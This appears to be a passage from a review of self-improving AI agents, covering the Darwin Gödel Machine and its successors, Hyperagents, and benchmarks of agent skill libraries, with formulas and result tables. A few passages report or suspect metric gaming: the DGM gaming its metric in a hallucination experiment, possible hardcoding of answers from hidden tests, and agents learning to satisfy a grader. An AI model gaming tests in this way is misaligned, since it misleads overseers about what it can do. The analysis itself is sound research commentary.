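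The guarantee depends on the axioms being correct. If the designers describe the environment wrongly in them, the machine can prove that a harmful change helps. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove some true statements, so the machine may also miss changes that would have helped.

The practical obstacle is much larger, because nobody can prove whether a given change will help a realistic AI system, as *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful to a coding agent, but may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different set-up. A proof would need axioms that describe how billions of weights respond to the new tool.

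Earlier programs modified themselves without proofs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that stored its problem-solving rules as code and rewrote them. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber used an algorithm that undid a learner's changes to itself unless its reward rate rose over the long term.

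### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also replaces proof with evidence from tests on programming tasks. Jenny Zhang and her colleagues modeled it on evolution. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions of its agent, makes altered copies of them and measures how well the copies program.

It starts with one simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other can only display or overwrite a whole file. A frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edits the agent's code. The agents work on two benchmarks. Each task in SWE-bench Verified includes a Python project and a description of a problem in it, and hidden tests check whether the agent's changes solve it. Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages, and most of them require writing one file from scratch.

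Each iteration produces one new agent. The DGM first picks a parent from the archive. It then gives a second language model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, along with the parent's attempted solution, the hidden tests and the test results. The DGM instructs o1 to propose one general improvement and to avoid anything that would help only with a particular project. The model writes its proposal as a feature request.

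The parent edits its own code to carry out this request. In one case, the DGM's agents improved the editing tool so it could show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. In another, they changed the scaffold to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt.

The altered copy is then tested in stages, since testing is expensive. It starts with ten tasks, and if it can still edit code, it moves on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and is one of the two best in the archive gets another 140. The archive keeps every copy that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new agents met this condition.

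Keeping the weaker versions helped in the SWE-bench run. Two ancestors of its best agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### Choosing a parent

The DGM favours agents that score well and have few working children, meaning altered copies that can still edit code. For agent $i$, let $\alpha_i$ be the share of tasks it solved and $n_i$ the number of its working children. The chance $p_i$ that the DGM picks it is

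$$s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}},\qquad h_i=\frac{1}{1+n_i},\qquad p_i=\frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}$$

The term $s_i$ rises steeply around a score of 50%, while $h_i$ shrinks as the agent has more working children. The table shows a worked example of one choice among three invented agents.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | $s_i$ | $h_i$ | $s_i h_i$ | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
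| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 25% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 69% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 6% |

Agent A has the best score, but the DGM will probably pick B because it has already tried building on A four times. If A had no children, its chance of being picked would be 63%. Suppose the DGM picks B, and B's child works and solves 45% of the tasks. At the next choice, the child's chance is 59% and B's falls to 21%, so the search tends to continue from the new agent. C still has a 4% chance, because an agent's chance only reaches zero if it solves every task.

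The term $h_i$ is the closest thing in the DGM to curiosity. It resembles the bonus in UCB, the slot-machine algorithm that favours buttons it has rarely pressed. But $h_i$ depends only on how many children an agent has, not on surprise or learning progress. People wrote it into the outer program, where the agents can't edit it.

### Results and the parts that produced them

After 80 iterations on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Picking the best of many noisy scores overstates the winner's ability, which probably explains part of the gap between 38.0% and 30.7%.

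Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. In one version, the initial agent made all the edits, so later edits did not benefit from the skills of better agents. In another, the DGM kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive. A third version kept the archive but always built on the best agent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
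| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive mattered most, since without it the system barely improved. With a growing archive of agents, an unchanging editor achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, without any self-reference. Letting improved agents make the edits added the other 11 and 10 points. The result still supports the idea that gains in programming skill carry over to self-modification, though that effect accounts for less than half of the total gain.

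The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the first two reduced versions cost about $10,000. All the versions ran for the same number of iterations, but not on the same budget. Testing is the main expense on SWE-bench, where sixty tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 for sixty Polyglot tasks on a cheaper model.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the run only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That spread is small for a random search, but the 50.0% on SWE-bench comes from a single run.

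They also tested whether the improved scaffolds worked with other language models. In the table, the first row for each benchmark lists the model that solved the tasks during the DGM run.

| Benchmark | Model solving the tasks | Initial agent | Best DGM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
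| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot results do so only weakly, because the evolved agent gained just over one point with either Claude model. Some of the Polyglot improvements may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the initial agent gave 32.0%, slightly more than the 80 iterations of self-modification achieved.

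Transfer between benchmarks is better evidence of general skill. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the initial agent's 14.2%, although the DGM had never tested it there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. The best agent from a run that used only Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in other programming languages as one that had evolved on all the languages.

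These tests also help answer a worry about cheating. Because o1 saw the hidden tests when it proposed improvements, the DGM could have written the answers into the agent's code, but memorised answers to SWE-bench tasks would not have helped on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues also checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of cheating, though the system did game its metric in a separate experiment on hallucination.

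### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that every task was solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit showing that many of the benchmark's tasks have serious problems, and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

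OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

Faulty tests lower the scores of the initial and evolved agents alike, so they can't explain the DGM's rise from 20.0% to 50.0%. The model's memory can't explain the rise directly either, because both agents used the same model, but better tools might have helped the model use fixes it partly remembered. This is less of a concern for the Polyglot result, since Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because developers are less likely to have trained models on it.

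The flaws matter more for recent systems that score above 70%. If about 16% of the tests reject correct solutions, an agent that solves every problem correctly may score only about 84%. An agent that scores higher may have memorized the expected answers.

The SWE-bench tasks also covered a narrow sample of programming, since the first 60 that guided the DGM's evolution come from only two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx.

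### What people still controlled

The DGM can change its scaffold but not what its language models know, because the models stay frozen. An agent could write a Python program that trains a new model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because of the computing it would require. The benchmark also stays the same, so an improvement always means solving more of the same kind of task. Zhang and colleagues call the search open-ended because it can branch from any version in the archive, but they acknowledge that a fully open-ended process would also change its goals.

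The agents also can't edit the program that manages the archive and chooses parents, or the instructions that tell o1 how to look for improvements. Several later systems replace one of these parts. Most use another procedure written by people, and only a few let the agent edit the procedure itself.

### Scoring a whole lineage

An agent can score well because of a change that leaves little room for further improvement, while a weaker agent may have a useful tool that its descendants can build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants will do. They therefore replaced the DGM's selection rule with one that scores an agent together with all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade.

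Let $C(a)$ be agent $a$ and all its descendants so far, and let $S(b)$ and $F(b)$ be the numbers of tasks that agent $b$ has solved and failed. The score of the clade is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\sum_{b\in C(a)}S(b)}{\sum_{b\in C(a)}\left[S(b)+F(b)\right]}$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, a lineage's capacity for producing good agents. In an invented example, agent X solves 30 of 60 tasks, and each of its three children solves 24. Agent Y solves only 24, but its two children solve 33 and 36. X's clade (X and its children) scores 102 out of 240, or 42.5%, and Y's scores 93 out of 180, or 51.7%, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour Y. If the DGM were choosing only between these two, it would pick X 58% of the time.

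The machine draws a plausible success rate at random for each lineage and builds on the agent whose lineage has the highest draw, so it doesn't always choose the lineage with the highest score. The range is wider for lineages that have had fewer tests. The ranges narrow as the budget runs out, so the search explores more at the beginning.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also reduces testing. The DGM tests every new agent on a set of tasks straight away, so an agent that fails nine in a row is still tested on the rest. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests one agent on one task at a time, and at each step it can either test an existing agent again or create a new one.

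The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.67% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues compared it with two older systems, the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which solved 50% and 53.33%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used 2.38 times less processor time. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as an agent that edits its whole codebase, with the best version so far making the next edit.

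The saving in processor time is substantial, but the difference in accuracy is small. The three scores match 34, 32 and 30 tasks solved out of 60, which suggests a 60-task test. If so, a few lucky answers could change the order. SICA also ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget, so it didn't compete on equal terms.

When run with a stronger model, GPT-5, on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, the winning agent matched the best human-designed agents whose results the benchmark's team had checked.

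Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with the true value of CMP could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine. The true value is the expected score of the best agent that a lineage will eventually contain, whereas their formula only averages the results so far. The proof also assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that trials are repeatable, and that only the final agent's score matters. Schmidhuber's analysis covers a machine that runs only once and uses up some of its time whenever it searches for proofs. The theorem is a good reason to look at descendants, but it doesn't give the working system the Gödel machine's guarantee.

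### Sharing experience between lineages

In the DGM, an agent learns only from its own line of ancestors. If one branch invents a good search tool and another a good editing tool, one branch would have to reinvent the other's tool for a descendant to have both. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets branches share what they learn. Its system picks two parents at a time and gives each one the records of both, including past code changes, a failed task and test results. Each parent then uses these records to edit its own code.

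The system chooses parents by multiplying an agent's score by the square root of its novelty. Novelty is the average difference between the set of tasks the agent solves and the sets solved by the four most similar agents. For example, an agent that solves 60% of the tasks with a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while one that solves 45% with a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 and ranks higher. An agent that solves unusual tasks can therefore become a parent even if it solves fewer tasks overall.

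Weng and colleagues ran their system and a version of the DGM until each had produced the same number of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, their best agent scored 71.0% and the DGM's 56.7%. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Each SWE-bench run cost about $13,000.

It is unclear how much of each system's improvement came from self-modification, because both switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the SWE-bench run and the second half of the Polyglot run. The switch affected both systems equally, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison between them. The SWE-bench comparison may also mix scores from different sets of tasks, because 71.0% is impossible on 60 tasks and 56.7% is impossible on the full 500.

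The code gives more direct evidence that sharing worked. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tools that appeared during the runs. Their best agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The DGM's best agent had five, though other branches of its archive had found the other four. Weng and colleagues' best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the DGM's.

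Weng and colleagues also put bugs into some agents' code by hand. Their system repaired the bugs in 1.4 iterations on average, compared with five for the DGM. But they had paired each faulty agent with a healthy one from its original group, which gave it a working example to learn from. The test shows the value of such an example, which a system may not have if a bad change spreads to the whole group.

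The self-rewriting agents reportedly scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, against 71.8% for the best human-designed agents, and 88.3% on Polyglot, against 52.0%. The human-designed agents used a different model, GPT-5, so the large gap on Polyglot reflects the models as well as the scaffolds.

### Building tools during a task

The DGM improves its agents only between tests, so an agent's code stays the same while it solves a problem. In *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), the agent starts with only the ability to run commands and adds to its own scaffold while it works on a real software problem. If a project has an unusual file format, for example, the agent could write a tool to read it before looking for the bug.

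The agent can be useful without an archive or a long series of benchmark runs. The paper reports that it outperforms the best human-designed agents on SWE-bench Verified and on the harder SWE-bench Pro. This is evidence that a recent model can build much of its own scaffold on demand. It is weaker evidence that improvements accumulate, because a tool that helps with one problem helps with later ones only if the agent keeps and reuses it.

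### Editing the improvement procedure

The DGM relies on the assumption that better programmers make better self-improvers. This is reasonable when the task is programming, but an agent that gets better at writing poems won't necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the improvement procedure into the code that the system can edit. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent chooses what to change instead of following a procedure that people wrote for finding improvements.

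This made little difference for programming. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 iterations, a gain similar to the DGM's. Zhang and colleagues then chose two very different tasks. In the first, the agent read an AI research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the second, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during evolution, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

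The table gives median final test scores from five runs of each method. A paper-review score of 0.71 means the agent predicted 71% of the decisions correctly.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM with instructions that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
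| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The initial agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the scoring program couldn't read them. An agent that fixed the format and guessed at random would get half the decisions right, which is most of the way from 0 to 0.710. The agent's judgement did improve, but it's better to compare 0.710 with the human-made reviewer's 0.630 than with zero.

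The full system also did better than the DGM with adapted instructions, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment does show that the system can replace instructions that people would otherwise have to rewrite for each new kind of task.

On the robot task, hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, which raises its body higher than standing tall does. The DGM with adapted instructions often wrote rewards that only made the robot stand tall. No one had told the hyperagents to make the robot jump, and the walking task they had practised on didn't teach them to.

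The meta agents also invented ways to manage their own work. One wrote a program to track each generation's scores. Another kept human-readable notes on why changes had succeeded or failed, as human engineers do. According to the notes, after generation 65 changed the paper reviewer's instructions, the new version accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time, down from 61% for generation 64. A meta agent concluded in the notes that the change had gone too far, and the next version introduced clear criteria for rejection.

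Zhang and colleagues tested whether these improvements in the procedure carried over to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze meta agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, and had each one produce up to 50 new task agents. The best task agents scored a median of 0.630, while the initial meta agent scored 0. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the evolved task agent, so almost all of the benefit came from the better improvement procedure. Meta agents from the adapted DGM gave no gain.

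This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn a way of improving itself that works on more than one kind of task. But the initial task agent again scored 0 because of its output format, so some of the evolved meta agents' early advantage may have come from diagnosing and fixing a formatting error.

Yu and colleagues apply a similar design to algorithms that search for the best solution to a numerical problem. One agent edits the algorithm, and another edits both agents' instructions. After 100 iterations from a deliberately simple starting point, the system produced algorithms that beat the best human-designed ones on three kinds of problem. It still chooses parents as the DGM does, based on their scores and numbers of children. Hyperagents also kept parent selection fixed in its main experiments, along with the tasks and scoring method, although Zhang and colleagues report early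 results with an editable selection rule.

### Whether the gains level off

The DGM's gains had not clearly stopped after 80 iterations. One of the setbacks in its best agent's lineage came at iteration 56, so that agent appeared later. The version in which the initial agent made every edit improved early but soon levelled off. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

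The mathematics-grading experiment ran for longer, and its gains did level off. After 200 iterations, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 and those that started with an evolved program reached 0.640, a difference that was not statistically significant. The frozen meta agents had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations. The evolved procedure seems to have brought the system to roughly the same level sooner.

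The system did better with a stronger starting point. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a human-made grading program, it raised the program's score on the test tasks from 0.670 to 0.700. Accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. These gains are useful but modest for 200 iterations.

The frozen model is probably part of what limits these agents. In the DGM's transfer tests, the initial agent did no better on SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with 3.5. But with the evolved scaffold, the newer model scored 59.5%, 9.5 points more than the older one. A better scaffold lets a model use more of its abilities, and a newer model has more abilities to use. This fits Byrnes's view that an agent with frozen weights will eventually run out of things it can learn. But these experiments can't show that the model is the only limit, since their budgets and numbers of iterations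 were also small.

Benchmark scores are a poor way to tell whether self-improvement is leveling off. Scores can't exceed 100%, and no system can legitimately get close to that on SWE-bench Verified, so every successful system will appear to level off. A score can also stay flat while the system makes improvements faster or at lower cost, which would matter a great deal over a longer run.

Researchers could measure the ability to improve more directly by freezing the meta agents from iterations 0, 50, 100 and 200 of one run and giving each the same budget to improve the same fresh task agent in a field new to all of them. If improvement were self-accelerating, each later meta agent would produce larger gains, and the differences between them would grow. If the gains stopped rising after iteration 50, the system would have learned a few good engineering habits and then stopped finding new ones.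 Zhang and colleagues have made only one such comparison, between initial and evolved meta agents, and they say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

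## Controlled tests of whether growing skill libraries keep helping

An agent can also build on its earlier work by saving skills and reusing them, without changing its own code. Voyager's saved programs helped it with new tasks, but only in one game and over short runs. The approach has spread quickly since then. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on changing skill libraries and closely related topics, of which two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

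Many recent systems store a skill as a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description. If it decides to use the skill, it reads the full instructions, and it opens the scripts only when it needs them.

### The life of one skill

In *AutoSkill*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 1,858 skills from 22,511 long conversations between real people and ChatGPT, about one skill for every twelve conversations. One of these, professional_text_rewrite, tells an assistant to improve the grammar, fluency and tone of an English text without changing its meaning, and to leave out comments and alternative versions.

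A skill like this can start with a user's complaint. Suppose a user asks for a more professional version of a letter, then objects that the assistant added an explanation. A language model is prompted to look for lasting requirements in the user's messages and to ignore one-off requests and details of the particular letter. It might extract a rule against adding explanations and write it up as a candidate skill, with a name, a description, instructions and phrases that should trigger its use.

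The software then finds the stored skill most similar to the candidate and uses a second prompt to have a model decide whether to add the candidate as a new skill, merge it with the existing one or discard it. If the user later complains that a rewrite dropped a date, merging makes sense. The model then combines the two texts using a third prompt, and the software raises the version number. The rewriting skill had reached version 0.1.34, meaning it had been revised 34 times since its creation. A Chinese skill for responding like a good counsellor was still at its first version.

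To retrieve a skill, the software first rewrites the user's latest message as a search query, because a message like "make this sound better" means little by itself. It then fetches the few best-matching skills that pass a minimum score and adds them to the context window with an instruction to ignore any that don't fit.

AutoSkill decides whether to add or merge a skill by comparing texts, without trying the skill out. The version number 0.1.34 therefore indicates 34 edits, but doesn't show that the latest version rewrites letters better than the first. None of AutoSkill's three choices is to delete a skill that has stopped being useful.

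Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe a system with both missing steps. It tries each proposed change to the library on a separate set of tasks and keeps the change only if the score rises. It also tracks the usefulness, or utility, of every skill. If $u$ is a skill's utility and $\bar r$ is the agent's average result on the latest tasks for which it received that skill, the update is

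$$u \leftarrow 0.6\,u + 0.4\,\bar r$$

Suppose the rewriting skill has a utility of 0.5, and the agent then averages only 0.2 over each of the next three rounds. Its utility falls to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.26. The search for skills takes this into account by giving each one the score

$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{rel}} + 0.6\,u$$

where $R_{\text{rel}}$ measures how relevant the skill looks to the task. A skill with a relevance of 0.9 and a utility of 0.3 scores 0.54, so it loses to one with a relevance of 0.6 and a utility of 0.8, which scores 0.72.

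When a skill's utility drops below a set threshold, SELM moves it to a "graveyard" and blocks reuse of its name. This only partly stops a frozen model from writing the same faulty skill again after it is deleted, because the model could save the same bad advice under another name. Utility also depends on how hard the tasks are, so a good skill used mainly on difficult tasks may look useless.

### SkillFlow and the difference between writing skills and repairing them

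*SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents can write useful skills from their own experience. It has 166 office tasks in 20 families of eight or nine. The tasks in a family apply the same workflow to different material. One workflow, for example, is to read several series of figures, align and adjust them, and calculate how closely they move together. GPT-5.3-Codex created the tasks from existing ones, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them, and people checked the results. Both models were also tested on the benchmark.

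The agent starts each family of tasks with an empty skill library. After the first task, it receives a record of its attempt and a description of what was missing or wrong. The underlying model then writes a patch, which can add, change or delete skill files, and the agent moves on to a harder task with the updated library. Zhao and colleagues compared the results with those of the same agent without saved skills.

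| Model | Tasks solved without skills (of 166) | Tasks solved with its own skills | Skills per family | Share of tasks that used a stored skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 118 | 1.05 | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 47 | 58 | 2.50 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 92 | 2.55 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 | 61 | 1.05 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 101 | 1.50 | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92 | 93 | 1.50 | 67% |
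| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 94 | 2.55 | 53% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 62 | 61 | 4.60 | 51% |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 75 | 74 | 5.45 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41 | 40 | 5.20 | 67% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87 | 77 | 1.10 | 85% |

On average, the models solved three more tasks with skills than without, a gain of less than two percentage points. Opus 4.6 solved 14 more with skills, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved 10 fewer. Differences of a single task could easily be due to chance.

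Frequent use of a skill doesn't show that it helps. Because each family's first task comes before any skill exists, an agent could use stored skills on at most 146 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex used them on 141 of these and had the worst result relative to working without them.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that small libraries of well-revised skills work best, which the table partly supports. The three models with the largest libraries saved more than one skill for every two tasks, and none of them benefited. But results for the five models that saved 1.5 skills or fewer per family ranged from a loss of ten tasks to a gain of 14, so a small library alone doesn't ensure a benefit.

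The run records suggest that the content of the skills matters more. Nearly every model could write a skill after a task, but few could recognise and fix a wrong one, so the same mistake carried over into later tasks in the family. Opus 4.6 came closest to stable learning. For example, after failing on spreadsheets because it mishandled the stored results of formulas, it repaired the relevant skill and used the new version later.

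Li finds that weaker models generally gain more from changing libraries, but SkillFlow shows no clear pattern. When its models are ranked by their performance without skills, the strongest gained the most tasks, the second-weakest (MiniMax M2.5) gained 11, and the weakest lost one.

### Comparing a library with plain context

An agent with a skill library might improve simply because it remembers what happened earlier. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from that of the skills. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks run roughly from easy to hard, in an order that lets the agent practise skills that later tasks need. After each task, the agent gets feedback from the grader and can create or revise skills.

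Guan and colleagues first compared agents that worked through the whole sequence of tasks with agents that started afresh on each one. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Working through the sequence helped in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, and raised the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16%.

They then added a third condition, in which the agent kept its earlier context and the grader's feedback but could not write or change skills. They ran it with the two stronger models in law, finance and healthcare. These are the average scores over the six combinations of model and field, counting only tasks where every condition produced a valid answer.

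| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fresh start on every task | 0.469 |
| Earlier context and feedback | 0.585 |
| Earlier context and feedback, plus a skill library | 0.582 |

The library did not raise the average score, but its effect varied by type of task. On questions with one short correct answer, the agent with a library did better in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended tasks, which a language model graded against a list of criteria, the agent with context alone did better in five of six. In law, for instance, Opus 4.7 scored 0.366 on the open-ended tasks with context alone and 0.270 with a library. Guan and colleagues suggest that saved procedures help an agent produce a fixed format reliably, but can lead it to reuse an earlier solution when a task calls for a new one.

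The agents may have learned partly how to satisfy the grader. On healthcare questions with one correct answer, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.321 when it started afresh and 0.857 in the other two conditions. It could hardly have learned that much medicine from feedback on a few dozen questions. Learning how to write answers the grader would accept would more easily explain the jump, though Guan and colleagues' scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

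GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, built larger libraries than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. Guan and colleagues also found its skills to be of lower quality, which they think is because it saved narrow skills for particular tasks instead of combining related experience into general ones. The Qwen models did much the same in SkillFlow, which makes the finding more believable, though this comparison covers only two models. GPT-4o still benefited from experience despite its poor library, improving by 0.077 over the sequence, about 30% of its starting score. GPT-5.3-Codex improved by 0.098, or about 18%. GPT-4o's gain may have come mainly from context and feedback, but nobody ran it with context alone.

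GPT-5.3-Codex did well in ContinualSkillBench and badly in SkillFlow, but its skill library didn't help much in either. In ContinualSkillBench, adding the library to context alone changed its score by +0.012 in law, +0.014 in finance and −0.035 in healthcare, so its large gain came from something other than the library. In SkillFlow, where the library was the only thing the agent carried from one task to the next, it solved ten fewer tasks than without it.

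The benchmarks give conflicting results for plain context, meaning an agent's earlier history without a skill library. When Zhao and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the full history of its earlier tasks in place of a library, it solved only 51.04%, compared with 62.65% with no history and 71.08% with skills. However, a single run on 166 tasks cannot produce a score of 51.04%, since 84 correct would be 50.6% and 85 would be 51.2%. Unless the score is an average over several runs, the control probably covered only some of the tasks, which would weaken the comparison. The results may also differ because raw records of spreadsheet work can be long and full of irrelevant detail, whereas the ContinualSkillBench agent continued a session that included the grader's comments.

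A hundred tasks is also a short test. An agent that works for a year cannot fit its whole history in its context window, and a skill library might then work better simply because it is smaller. Researchers could check this by running both versions on a task sequence many times longer than the window.

### Skills from people, from the agent and from a stronger model

SkillsBench, another 2026 benchmark, tests agents with and without skills supplied from outside. According to Guan and colleagues, it found that agents do significantly better with well-written expert skills. *SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that, by comparison, the skills agents wrote for themselves had negligible benefit or even did harm, and that some curated skills also hurt performance.

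Hu and colleagues ran their own comparison on SkillsBench tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved completely.

| Skills the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 13.1% |
| One document from a human expert | 36.3% | 19.9% |
| One document from Claude Opus 4.6, never revised | 34.5% | 16.5% |
| A library that SELM built and revised | 50.7% | 34.2% |

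Opus's single attempt at writing a skill helped a little, and the human expert's document helped slightly more, but both were far behind a library revised over many rounds. The gap shows how much scored practice adds to a first draft. It isn't a fair comparison of people and models, because one human document had to serve a whole benchmark that ranges from finance to cybersecurity, and its author didn't get to revise it after watching the agent fail.

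Hu and colleagues also varied which model managed the skill library by analysing the records and writing and deleting skills. The agent using the skills was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model that scored 16.4% without any skills, on a measure that gives credit for partial solutions. It scored 20.5% with a library it managed itself, 24.8% with one managed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 31.3% with one managed by Opus 4.6, so it could follow much better skills than it could write.

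This result also bears on Byrnes's claim that notes can't replace learning. Opus 4.6 scored 40.4% on the same tasks without skills, nine points higher than the small model scored with skills written by Opus. The skills transferred only some of the stronger model's ability. The remaining gap might come from concepts that text can't convey, as Byrnes would expect, or from the small model making mistakes while following good instructions.

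### The cost of a library that only grows

SELM's ablations show what each management step contributes to Opus 4.6's score on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks. The agent scored 44.3% with no skills.

| Version of SELM | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 56.5% |
| Without periodic summaries of patterns across skills | 53.1% |
| Without the graveyard | 50.4% |
| Without utility in the search for skills | 49.2% |
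| Without any utility score | 46.3% |
| Without the summaries or the slower updates that consolidate skills | 42.7% |
| Without testing changes before accepting them | 42.5% |

Without the tests, the agent did slightly worse than if it had never saved a skill. Some of its edits were harmful, though they must have looked reasonable to the model that proposed them. Hu and colleagues write that the utility mechanisms add only 2.9 points, but their own figures imply a loss of 7.3 points without utility in the search and 10.2 without any utility score.

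In a run with Qwen3-30B-A3B, doubling the library from five skills to ten left the score at 17.5% on the tasks used for checking changes. In the next round, SELM added only two skills and voted down four, and the score rose to 30.0%. These scores match 7 and 12 correct answers out of 40, so the improvement may amount to only five more tasks solved.

SkillForge, which Ge and colleagues built, also deletes skills, but trains the agent's weights at the same time. A new skill begins on trial, becomes active after enough uses and counts as stable if the agent succeeds at least 70% of the time with it. SkillForge retires an active skill if its success rate is below 40% after enough uses to judge it. Kimi K2.5, a larger model, rewrites middling skills after studying recent failures. Ge and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on household tasks in a text-based game, shopping in a simulated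 online store, and questions that require searching. The table shows the final number of skills and the success rate.

| Version | Household tasks | Shopping | Questions with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SkillForge | 100 skills, 92.4% | 95 skills, 78.4% | 85 skills, 48.7% |
| Never retires a skill | 132 skills, 91.4% | 121 skills, 75.9% | 111 skills, 47.9% |
| Never writes a new skill | 44 skills, 91.8% | 66 skills, 76.8% | 41 skills, 48.2% |
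| Leaves the starting library unmanaged | 44 skills, 89.8% | 66 skills, 72.6% | 41 skills, 46.3% |

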